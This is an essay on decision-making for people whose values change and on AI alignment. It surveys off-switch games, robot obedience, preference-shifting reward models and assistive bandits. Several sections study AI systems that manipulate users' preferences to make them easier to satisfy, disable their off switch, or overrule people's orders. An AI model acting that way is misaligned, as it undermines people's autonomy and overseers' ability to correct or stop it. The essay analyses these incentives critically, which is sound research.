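Going scores higher when w is below 6/11, or about 0.55. With equal weights, it wins by 5.5 to 5.

Comparing the earlier and later selves' satisfaction, or adding up their weighted scores, requires assuming that both selves use the same scale, so that a 9 from one means more than a 7 from the other. Letting one self decide alone doesn't require this assumption.

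### Letting the present self decide

In standard decision theory, as Villiger notes, people choose based only on their current preferences, so the woman should stay. This has some appeal because the decision is hers to make now, and if she stays, she will never become the person who would love living abroad.

It also seems right in cases of temptation. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines wanting at 1pm to spend five minutes on social media, knowing that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. After logging off, he will again think that five minutes would have been best. Most people side with his preferences at 1pm. Pettigrew suggests this may be because the change lasts only while he is online. The woman's new values would last for years, so there is less reason to dismiss them.

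The rule is harder to accept when people can bind their future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his pension payments to effective charities after he retires. Fernando wants this now, but he expects that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children, and he can't reverse the decision. If only his present values count, he should sign up, however strongly he will object later.

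Some philosophers defend "resolute choice", choosing the plan that looks best now and then sticking to it. Pettigrew objects that, on this view, someone who chose a plan for her whole life could never rationally act on new values. He doubts that the past should have so much control over her later choices.

The same problem arises with AI assistants that remember instructions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. If she is only tempted, the assistant should probably refuse, but if she has reconsidered how she wants to live, it should probably order the food. An assistant that always followed her present self would order it in both cases.

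### Letting the later self decide

The later self has a good claim to decide, because she has to live with the result and knows what it is like. Later reports can also suffer from poor memory and rationalisation, but even if hers are accurate, there is still a question of which later self to ask, because the woman will approve of her choice whether she stays or goes.

In other cases, people will regret whatever they do. In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the book poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her current standards, which the book would have met, and will wish she had written it.

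Future approval can also favour a choice that seems clearly wrong. Deborah, another of Pettigrew's examples, wants a baby but has a virus. A child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child she conceives in three months will face no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and prefer having that child to having any other. She can therefore predict that she will be glad she didn't wait, but this is a poor reason to conceive now.

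Another objection is that whoever influences a decision can also produce the later approval. By one test, a nudge, which is a mild form of steering, is legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards. Pettigrew discusses an objection by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argue that this test often fails when the nudge leads to an experience that changes the person's values. She may approve only because the nudge changed her. An adviser who persuaded the woman to emigrate could likewise point to her score of 9, even if he had tricked her into going.

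### Looking for a standard that stays the same

The conflict would disappear if something more basic stayed the same while a person's preferences changed. Someone may prefer rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety because she has always liked whatever gives her the most physical pleasure. Pettigrew replies that it is hard to identify anything similar that stays the same when somebody who didn't want children becomes a devoted parent.

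Another idea is to ask which preferences the person would prefer to have. This works for Pettigrew's Giang, who values seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more. He expects that spending time with a more light-hearted friend would change him in this way. But the woman who is thinking of emigrating may be glad of her current values now and equally glad of her new ones once she has moved. Her preferences about her preferences then conflict in the same way as her preferences about where to live.

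Philosophers have also proposed following a person's "true self", so that someone's urge to stay online doesn't count as what he really wants. But neither of the woman's two sets of values is obviously a passing urge, so she would need some other reason to call one of them her true self.

### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew answers that a person should choose as if she were deciding for a group. He describes himself as a collective of different selves with different values. Each self, when it decides, should use a weighted average of its own utilities and those of past and future selves. This prevents the present self from ignoring the others and a future self from determining the choice just because it will be pleased with the outcome.

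Unlike the weighted sum above, his rule leaves out of an option's score any future self who would not exist if the woman chose that option. If she stays, her values don't change, so staying scores 7 whatever the weights. Going still scores 9 − 7w, so it wins only when w is below 2/7, or about 0.29, instead of 6/11 under the weighted sum.

With equal weights, going wins by 5.5 to 5 when both selves score both options, but staying wins by 7 to 5.5 under Pettigrew's rule. Someone might defend his rule by arguing that a self who never exists can't be disappointed. But then her present self's objections to going would count, while her would-be self's objections to staying would not.

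The result also depends on whether the two selves use the same scale. Suppose her would-be self uses bigger numbers for the same strength of feeling, so that her 3 and 9 correspond to 1.5 and 4.5 on the present self's scale. When both selves score both options, going then wins only if w is below 3/8. Staying also becomes the more satisfying path, by 7 to 4.5.

Some errors affect only some of the methods. If the would-be self's numbers are both 3 points too high, her true values are 0 for staying and 6 for going. The threshold when both selves score both options is still 6/11, because the gap between her two numbers is unchanged. But staying is now the more satisfying path, by 7 to 6, and going can't come out ahead under Pettigrew's rule at any weight.

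A designer could score each self's favourite option 1 and its least favourite 0, and stipulate that the two selves' scores are comparable. If both selves score both options, going wins whenever w is below one half. But a slight preference then counts as much as a strong one, so this method discards the information about strength that made weighing attractive.

There is also no obvious way to choose the weights. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. It would be odd if those years of wanting obliged her to join a band now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that dividing a person into time-slices ignores the practical unity that makes her one person. The woman who moves makes plans and promises that connect her life before and after the move, which two unrelated people wouldn't do. Weighting the selves forces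 a designer to state how much each one counts, which is better than hiding the choice, but it doesn't justify any particular weights.

### When an AI system can change the standard

The choice becomes more serious when an AI system can influence how a person changes. Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It consists of states of the world, the system's possible actions, the person's possible "cognitive states", a reward function for each cognitive state, and probabilities for how each action changes both the world and the person. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same person can therefore judge the same event differently in different cognitive states.

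Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob originally values each exposure at −100, but the first one makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each one at 100. If Bob judges each exposure as it happens, ten are worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so a system that maximises this total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

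They compare eight notions of alignment. To see how these differ, suppose an AI adviser can either leave the woman alone, in which case she stays, or persuade her to emigrate. Suppose also that her four numbers apply to each year, and that her values change at the end of her first year abroad. If each year is judged by the values she holds during it, then over H years going is worth 2 + 9(H − 1) and staying is worth 7H. Going is worth more if H is at least 4, and at four years the totals are 29 and 28.

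| Notion of alignment | What the system aims for | Result for the woman | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each year, as she judges it at the time | Go, if it plans at least four years ahead | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | All the years, as she judges them at the end | Go | Ignores everything she objected to earlier |
| Initial reward | All the years, as she judges them now | Stay | Can lock in her present values or make her later self miserable |
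| Natural shifts reward | Each year, as she would have judged it without the system | Stay | Can't help her improve on the values she would have had anyway, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how her values develop | Stay | Often leaves the system with nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The current year only | Stay | Makes the system less capable and still permits influence that pays off at once |
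| Privileged reward | All the years, by one standard that the designer considers correct | Depends on the standard | The designer has to choose the standard |
| ParetoUD | Only what every possible self rates at least as highly as inaction | Stay | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems come close to several of these under simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward, because users click on what they want at that moment. They compare standard RLHF for language models to final reward, because a rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced her, though she hasn't yet acted on it. Training a reward model once and then maximising its reward over long conversations is closer to initial reward.

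Carroll and colleagues show that a system optimizing initial reward can still change people, even though it gains nothing by changing the standard it has to meet. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek most wants to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will then value each period at −10. Natural shifts reward fails here too, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

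Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and over a long enough period, real-time reward will favour influencing a person if their average reward after the change is higher than the best average without influence. This is true of the woman, whose averages are 9 and 7. Planning only for the short term would stop the adviser from persuading her to go, but it can encourage clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but later reduces trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

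ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, formalizes the requirement that both selves approve. A policy has to be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have, so no possible self can complain that the system left her worse off than if it had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another.

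But it favours inaction. The woman stays if the adviser does nothing, so her present self can veto going. Suppose instead that her residence permit is about to expire and she will have to leave unless the adviser helps her renew it. Helping would now make things worse for her would-be self, who can veto it, so she leaves. The two cases have the same four numbers and differ only in the default.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same influence can seem desirable if the same mathematics is given a different story. If Bob hated his first piano lesson and loved every later one, his numbers could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy theory example. No formula that uses only those numbers can classify the lessons as good for him and the conspiracy theories as bad.

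Carroll and colleagues' examples are simple and use no data from real people, so they show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. The examples also assume that the designer knows all the reward functions and how they change. Carroll and colleagues observe that this makes the conclusion stronger, because the conflict remains even with perfect information.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

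Real designers have only people's answers, which can change even when nothing important has happened to those people. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often answers changed by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as number of dependent children, years of life they would gain and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions, over a period of up to two weeks.

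Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in a new order and with the patients sometimes on opposite sides, so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and the results come from the 404 of these who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated comparisons between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the decision was harder.

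Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart the sessions were, the less the models agreed. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. AI models made prediction errors 5–16% more often for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent, and these errors increased over time.

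A count of changed answers can't distinguish these patterns. Suppose two people each see the same pair of patients twice in each of four sessions. One chooses patient A both times in the first two sessions and B both times in the last two. The other chooses A once and B once in every session. Both have chosen each patient four times out of eight, so a Boltzmann model that pooled the answers would infer that both were indifferent. But the first person's answers suggest a change of mind, while the second person's suggest noise or indifference. Asking a question twice in the same session therefore helps a designer judge whether someone changed their mind between sessions.

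A consistent change isn't necessarily an improvement. Someone might start choosing between patients only by the years of life they would gain, either because she has decided that nothing else is fair or because she is bored and wants to finish quickly. Her choices could be the same in both cases. Asking for her reasons may help, though she might not know them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are a poor guide to how and why people change, and that an AI system should respond to new moral reasoning but not to tiredness.

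The participants never lived with the results of their decisions, so the study provides a baseline for ordinary inconsistency but doesn't measure how experience changes people. A designer who surveys emigrants before and after they move should also survey similar people who stay. If 15% of those who stay change their answers, a change among 18% of the emigrants is weak evidence that moving altered their values. Dropout also matters, since only a third of the people who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks completed three sessions, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

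### Judging how the change came about

The woman might come to love her new country because she makes friends there, or because an adviser isolates her from everyone at home. Her scores could be the same either way, but most people would object to the isolation. An appealing response is to judge the process that changed her, instead of asking whether her earlier or later self is right.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose an approach of this kind in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should govern that influence. Their system would maximise its best estimate of a person's wellbeing over time, subject to five constraints.

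- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied she may be with what happened when she looks back at the end.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far her preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system to make her factual beliefs less accurate, on average, where those beliefs affect what she wants.
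- *Empowerment under uncertainty* tells the system to keep her future options open when it isn't sure what she wants.

Reflective endorsement doesn't help much in deciding which judgement counts, because it relies on the person's values at the end. The woman would endorse whichever she chose, staying or going, and Bob would endorse his life as a conspiracy theorist. Epistemic integrity protects Bob better, since conspiracy theories would make his beliefs less accurate. It doesn't help with the woman's decision, because she can come to value independence over old friendships without believing anything false.

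Much therefore depends on bounded influence, but its formula has problems. It measures the distance between the person's preferences and the baseline at each step and adds up the distances. Suppose the adviser persuades the woman to emigrate, and the baseline is that she stays. Her value for staying falls by 4 and her value for going rises by 7, a distance of 11 on one of the measures that Kanwal and Tran suggest. If the change lasts ten years, it uses 110 points of her influence budget, while a change that disappears after a year uses only 11. The rule thus penalises lasting changes most, including good ones, and it ignores direction, so becoming kinder counts as much as becoming crueller by the same amount.

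Kanwal and Tran also want to limit the speed of change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline at each step. With a cap of 3, the woman could never move more than 3 points from the baseline, even if she changed gradually over twenty years. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap how much the distance grows from one step to the next.

These problems could be fixed, and Kanwal and Tran describe their formulas as a sketch. They report no experiments, and they leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how strict each limit should be. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. The proposal is useful as a list of things to monitor, and it would catch some kinds of manipulation that a satisfaction score would reward. But even a perfect test of the process wouldn't determine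 whether the woman should emigrate. Both options pass if she can change in an acceptable way by going and remain herself by staying.

### Using the norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They argue that it should follow norms suited to its role, and that these should come from public agreement. They point out that RLHF already does something like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than what they would want for themselves.

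They suggest some norms by describing a good assistant. It doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that what she wants in one situation carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It lets her values develop through exploration and reflection without manipulating her, and it respects other people's interests.

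Such an assistant wouldn't need to know how much weight the woman's would-be self deserves, or whether her 9 means more than her 7. It could describe what emigrants tend to find and leave the decision to her. This is an advantage over every method that has to compare the two selves. The approach helps less when the assistant has to act, because the norms can conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, which would support refusing Alice's order for fast food. They also say that an assistant should respect her autonomy and let her values change, which would support placing the order.

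The norms also rely on distinguishing acceptable influence from manipulation, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit is hard. People would have to agree on where the line falls, and their judgements might be as unstable as those in the kidney study. But they could at least debate a published rule about earlier instructions, whereas a weight hidden in a training objective is difficult to challenge. They might decide that an assistant should place Alice's order but refuse to reopen a betting account for someone who had asked it last month never to do so.

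## Deciding when to defer, offer a trial or advise

An assistant defers to Alice when it lets her choice determine what it does, for example by placing her order for fast food. It may have two reasons to do so. Her choice is evidence of what is good for her, because she usually knows more than the assistant about her appetite and health. She is also entitled to choose her own dinner, even if she chooses badly.

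Ignorance affects these reasons differently. If someone who has never tasted durian orders mango, her choice isn't evidence of whether she would love durian. But she has as much right to order her own dinner as someone who has tasted everything on the menu, just as people have a right to decide whether to have children without knowing what it will be like. Missing facts can weaken her consent. If the assistant knows that a curry contains peanuts and she doesn't, ordering it doesn't mean she has agreed to eat peanuts. The assistant should tell her what it knows, but it can't expect her to know how durian tastes before she decides whether to try it.

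### The off-switch game

The best-known mathematical argument for deference relies on the first reason. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot that maximises a person's utility would let her switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to her compared with doing nothing, but it doesn't know U. It has three options.

- It can act at once, which gives her U.
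- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which gives her U, or switches it off, which gives her 0.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which restates the model, chance picks U at the start and only the person learns its value. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so a robot that waits for her decision gets the benefit of good actions and avoids the harm of bad ones.

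Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for a traveller. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it avoids a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 on average.

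Asking still helps a little when Rob is fairly confident. If the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

All of this depends on U and her decision being connected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare her with lightning, which might also switch a robot off. Lightning is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, so a robot would gain nothing by giving it a chance to strike.

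### How much the person has to know

The same reasoning works for someone who doesn't know U but has some information about it. Suppose the system has already told her everything it knows, and she approves the action if its expected value, given all her information, is at least 0. Writing E for an average over the possibilities, the gain from deferring to her is

E[max(E[U | the person's information], 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

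The first term is what she gets on average if she decides. The second is what she gets if the system acts on its best guess. The gain can't be negative, because someone with at least as much information as the system can always make the choice it would have made. If she has no information about U beyond the system's, E[U | the person's information] is just E[U], and the gain is zero.

Suppose a system will order mango, worth 0.6 to the diner, unless it switches the order to durian. Durian is worth 1 to her if she would love it and 0 if she wouldn't, so switching is worth either 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 or 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. With a 40% chance that she would love it, the expected value of switching, E[U], is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.2, so the system would keep the mango order.

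| What the diner knows about durian | Gain from deferring to her |
|---|---|
| How it tastes to her | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| How it smells to her, which is a clue to the taste | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Only the odds that the system knows too | 0 |

The middle row is based on a 40% chance that she likes the smell. If she does, her chance of loving the fruit rises to 70%, and switching is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If she doesn't, it falls to 20% and she stays with mango. If liking the smell raised the chance only to 55%, she would order mango either way, and the gain would be zero even though she had information the system lacked.

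Random errors reduce the gain. Under the Boltzmann choice model with β = 5, a diner who has tasted durian still orders the wrong fruit occasionally, and the gain from deferring to her falls from 0.16 to about 0.12. A newcomer orders durian 27% of the time although she expects less from it, so deferring to her costs about 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.05 per meal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for cases where the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve. The gain is

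σ² × S − |μ| × C,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's estimate, S is how sharply her chance of approving rises with U, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. A newcomer's approval doesn't depend at all on how durian would really taste to her, so S is 0 and only the cost remains. For this purpose, she is no better than lightning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car has a clear task and the toddler is unlikely to notice a real fault.

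### Russell's untried durian

Russell said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that he had never tried durian and didn't know whether he would love it or find it disgusting, so he was "genuinely uncertain" about his own preference structure. He concluded that nobody can build the right objective into a machine, and that a machine has to know that it doesn't know the objective. Such a machine would ask permission and let people switch it off.

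He is right that nobody could give a machine an objective that includes his taste for durian. But the machine wouldn't learn that taste by asking him whether to order durian, since he doesn't know either. The machine's uncertainty gives it an informational reason to defer only if he knows something it doesn't. He probably knows some relevant things, such as whether he is hungry or feels adventurous that evening, so asking him still makes sense.

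Russell acknowledges the complication, and some versions of the assistance game allow for it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he also reports that a robot that knows nothing about someone's preferences will still take actions that widen her choices. For the newcomer, the robot could find a restaurant that serves both fruits.

*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's book, discusses a related objection called "fully updated deference". A system could watch people until it had learned everything it could about what they want, and it would then have no reason to let them correct it. The reviewer allows that this might be fine if the system had learned their true preferences, but worries that the approach needs each of a series of components to be accurate enough.

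Russell, quoted in the magazine article *ai and uncertainty*, says that a machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent, and adds that people aren't born with fixed reward functions. This is only a partial answer, because a system could remain uncertain forever about whether the newcomer would love durian and still gain nothing by asking her. On some questions, a system has no informational reason to defer even when it still has more to learn.

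### Why a gain of zero doesn't justify overruling her

The formula counts only how good the outcome is for her, not whether she agreed to it. Ordering for adults without their agreement, for their own good, is paternalism, and people object to it even when it works. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her, even if he correctly predicts that she will be glad afterwards. A designer could add a penalty to the formula for acting without consent, but would then have to decide how much benefit outweighs a refusal. It is better to treat consent as a limit on what the system may do.

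Overruling someone who has as much information as the system also usually gains little. If the system has shared all its information with the newcomer, they both estimate durian's value at 0.4 and so rank mango higher. Overruling her would prevent only her occasional slips, which lower the average value of her meals by 0.05, and the system could prevent many of those by asking her to confirm the order.

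The system's own estimates may also be wrong. Neth points out that a system might mishear what someone says. Suppose Rob is in the more confident case, where the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, and mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, 2% of the time. Asking and acting on the answer it hears is worth about 39.7, less than the 40 from booking outright. If Rob hears a refusal, the booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, because the traveller may well have said yes. By this calculation, Rob should book a hotel that she has apparently refused, though most people would want Rob to ask again.

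Neth gives other reasons why uncertainty may not lead to deference. A system that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information, because information can mislead. A system that doubts it will update its beliefs correctly may expect even free information to lead to worse decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot with other sources of information about U might do better by disabling its off switch, learning from those sources, and deciding for itself.

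Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, particularly when it had many actions to choose from. A designer who wants people to be able to refuse should therefore build in that ability directly, instead of relying on the system to calculate each time that listening is worthwhile.

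### Obedience when the model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person at every step and can either follow it or do something else. The person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far.

They prove that a robot that makes the best use of this evidence does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does strictly better whenever it has good reason to depart from an order, because a hundred past orders can reveal more about what she wants than the next one does. As the robot learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones. It eventually gains most from people who make many mistakes, although it takes longer to learn what they want.

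The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left some features she cared about out of the model. The robot then disobeyed more often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they instead added features she didn't care about, the robot was more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

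Suppose a system predicts what someone will order for dinner from taste and price alone. One evening she has an upset stomach and orders plain rice. The system can't represent her illness, so it treats the order as a mistake and brings her usual curry. A system that doesn't record what people have tasted can make a similar error. If someone who has never tried durian orders mango ten times, the system infers that she dislikes durian. When she finally orders durian to try it, the system treats that as a mistake and overrides her choice.

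Milli and colleagues suggest two safeguards. The first is for the robot to act on whichever preferences make a person's orders most probable, without weighing prior guesses about what she wants. This robot will follow her first order if some possible preferences would justify it and the designer sets a high enough cap on how strong those preferences can be. Its actions also don't depend on the designer's guess about how often she makes mistakes.

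The other safeguard is a trial period for the robot. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if it had seen no others. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until then.

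### Helping someone who is still learning

These models assume that the person knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, each round has three steps.

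1. The person asks for an option, based on what she has received so far and how rewarding it was.
2. The system sees her request and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. She receives that option and finds out how rewarding it is. The system never sees the reward.

If she already knows her tastes and asks for her favourite more often than anything else, the system can give her whatever she has asked for most. Occasional mistaken requests then do her no harm, and Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss stays finite however long she plays.

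The same rule can keep someone who is still learning from discovering what she prefers. If a newcomer always asks for the fruit she expects to like best, and that is mango, the system will serve mango every time, and neither she nor the system will learn that she would have loved durian. Chan and colleagues prove that a person can also miss her best option after trying it. If her first durian happens to be overripe, she may go back to asking for mango, and once mango becomes her most frequent request, the system may never serve durian again.

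The system can even do worse than leaving her alone. Without help, a newcomer who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 5 has a 96% chance of ordering durian at least once in ten meals. If the system has already seen a long run of mango orders, it will treat that durian order as a slip and serve mango, which prevents the error that would have taught her something.

Chan and colleagues show that a system can avoid the trap if the person is most likely to ask for the option that has been best on average in her experience so far. The system then has her keep trying every option, but less and less often. For example, it could serve the fruits in rotation at meals 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and her most frequent request at all other meals. That would mean 10 trials in the first 100 meals and 100 in the first 10,000. She gets enough experience to discover her favourite, while the share of meals used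 for trials and her average loss per meal both shrink towards zero.

Some people who choose badly alone are easy to help. In a version of the bandit problem where each reward is either 1 or 0, someone who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" asks for the same option again after a 1 and for a random different one after a 0. On her own, she keeps abandoning good options after one bad result, so her cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But a system that can't see her rewards can infer each one from her next request. If it served durian, it can tell that she enjoyed it if she asks for durian again, and that she didn't if she asks for anything else. The system can then use the best known method for the bandit problem as if it had seen every reward.

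Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to assist simulated people over 50 rounds with four options. They compared systems that had the correct model of how each person learned with one that assumed the person already knew her tastes but occasionally made mistakes.

| How the simulated person chooses | Change in total reward, correct model of her learning | Change in total reward, system assumes she already knows |
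|---|---|---|
| The best option so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option in proportion to her current belief that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| With a bonus for options she is unsure about, plus noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| By a nearly optimal method | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With help from the correct model, the win-stay, lose-shift player had a cumulative regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner playing alone. Four of the five players did worse with a system that assumed they already knew their tastes than with no help. A system with the wrong model of learning could also do harm, but one trained for the player in the first row helped all four imperfect learners. The last row shows that a system can add little for someone who already learns well, and Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss there to imperfect training.

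People whose early requests revealed more about their best option were easier to help. Chan and colleagues prove that this must be so, because a system can't reliably identify someone's favourite unless their requests contain enough information about it. Outside the model, a system can simply ask people how much they liked an option after trying it.

In another version, the system decides at the start of each round whether to choose for her or let her choose. After training, it first served all the options about equally often, so that she could find out what each was like. It then let her choose and watched, and for the remaining rounds it served the option it had inferred was her favourite. When the system assumed she already knew her tastes, it skipped the first stage.

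The people in these experiments were simulated, had fixed tastes and could not object. A real diner who ordered mango but kept getting durian would soon complain, even if the waiter turned out to be right about her taste. A real assistant can get most of the benefit by asking whether she would like to try durian tonight, or whether it may surprise her once a week. It can also turn the last stage into a suggestion, which she can ignore when her tastes change or she wants something else.

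In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) tried to correct a simulated person's aversion to risk. Their system could observe what kind of reward she received but had to infer how much she valued it. When the risky option was better on average, she earned 82.0 points alone and 84.1 with help, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safe option was better, help lowered her score from 161.4 to 159.2, a statistically significant drop. The system treated her caution as a mistake in both cases. A real person might prefer a steady result, and correcting her would then be paternalistic, because the system would have misunderstood what she wanted.

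### When a trial is worth it

A designer can work out when suggesting a trial would be in the newcomer's interest. If the newcomer can find out whether she likes durian only by ordering a whole one, she should try it, as before, when she has at least three meals. The first durian is worth 0.4 on average and each later meal 0.76, so over n meals the trial is worth 0.76n − 0.36, compared with 0.6n for mango every time.

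| Number of meals | Trying durian first | Always mango | Durian every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 7.24 | 6.00 | 4.00 |

The last column shows the values if she must keep her first choice for every meal. Durian is then worth 0.4n and mango 0.6n, so mango is the better choice however many meals lie ahead. The odds and the tastes are the same as before, but she can no longer use what she learns. A longer future makes a reversible trial of durian more attractive, but it also increases the expected loss from committing to durian, which is 0.2n.

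Many real decisions can be reversed, but at a loss. If going back to mango loses her 1 point, and she goes back whenever she dislikes durian, the trial loses another 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points on average. It then comes out ahead only from the seventh meal, whereas a free taste before she orders comes out ahead from the first.

A trial can be worthwhile even when she will probably dislike the result. If p is her chance of loving durian, the first meal leaves her worse off by 0.6 − p on average, and each later meal leaves her better off by 0.4 × p on average.

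| Chance that she would love durian | First number of meals at which a trial pays |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3 |
| 20% | 7 |
| 10% | 14 |
| 5% | 29 |

For someone who will eat fruit for decades, a 5% chance of liking durian is enough to justify trying it. An assistant therefore has reason to suggest things a person probably won't like, as long as a bad result would do little harm and she knows the suggestion is an experiment. This wouldn't apply if durian might trigger a dangerous allergy, because switching back to mango wouldn't undo the harm. The calculation also assumes that one meal shows whether she will like durian in the long run, but people are poor at predicting how their liking for a food will change when they eat it every day.

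The calculation can also justify manipulation if the designer applies it carelessly. It treats the traveller's later enjoyment as the discovery of a taste she already had. If the trial creates the taste, the same calculation would favour offering cigarettes to anyone likely to become addicted and enjoy them for years. On the podcast, Russell argued, without giving measurements, that social media algorithms gradually modify people's preferences because it is easier to predict what people with extreme tastes will click on. A system rewarded for clicks does have that incentive. Neth notes that Rob, too, might have an incentive to change the traveller's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, even if Rob always let her switch it off.

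### Giving advice without steering

When the system has better information than the person does, following her choice without advising her wastes that information. Suppose it has good evidence that 80% of people with the newcomer's tastes love durian, while she still thinks her chance is 40%. If the system doesn't tell her, she orders mango, worth 0.6, instead of durian, which has an expected value of 0.8. If the system overrules her and orders durian, she gets the higher expected value but doesn't get to choose. If it tells her about the evidence and she believes it, she can choose durian herself. She can also take into account information the system lacks, such as that the smell makes her sick. When people understand the advice and give it the right weight, advising them and then deferring does at least as well on average as overruling them.

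People don't always give advice the right weight. Most participants in Gilbert and colleagues' speed-dating experiments underestimated how useful another person's reaction would be. In the restaurant, the system could offer a taste to a diner who doubts its evidence. If she can't try the option first, the system can explain where the evidence comes from and how much people's reactions vary, but it should then accept that she may disagree.

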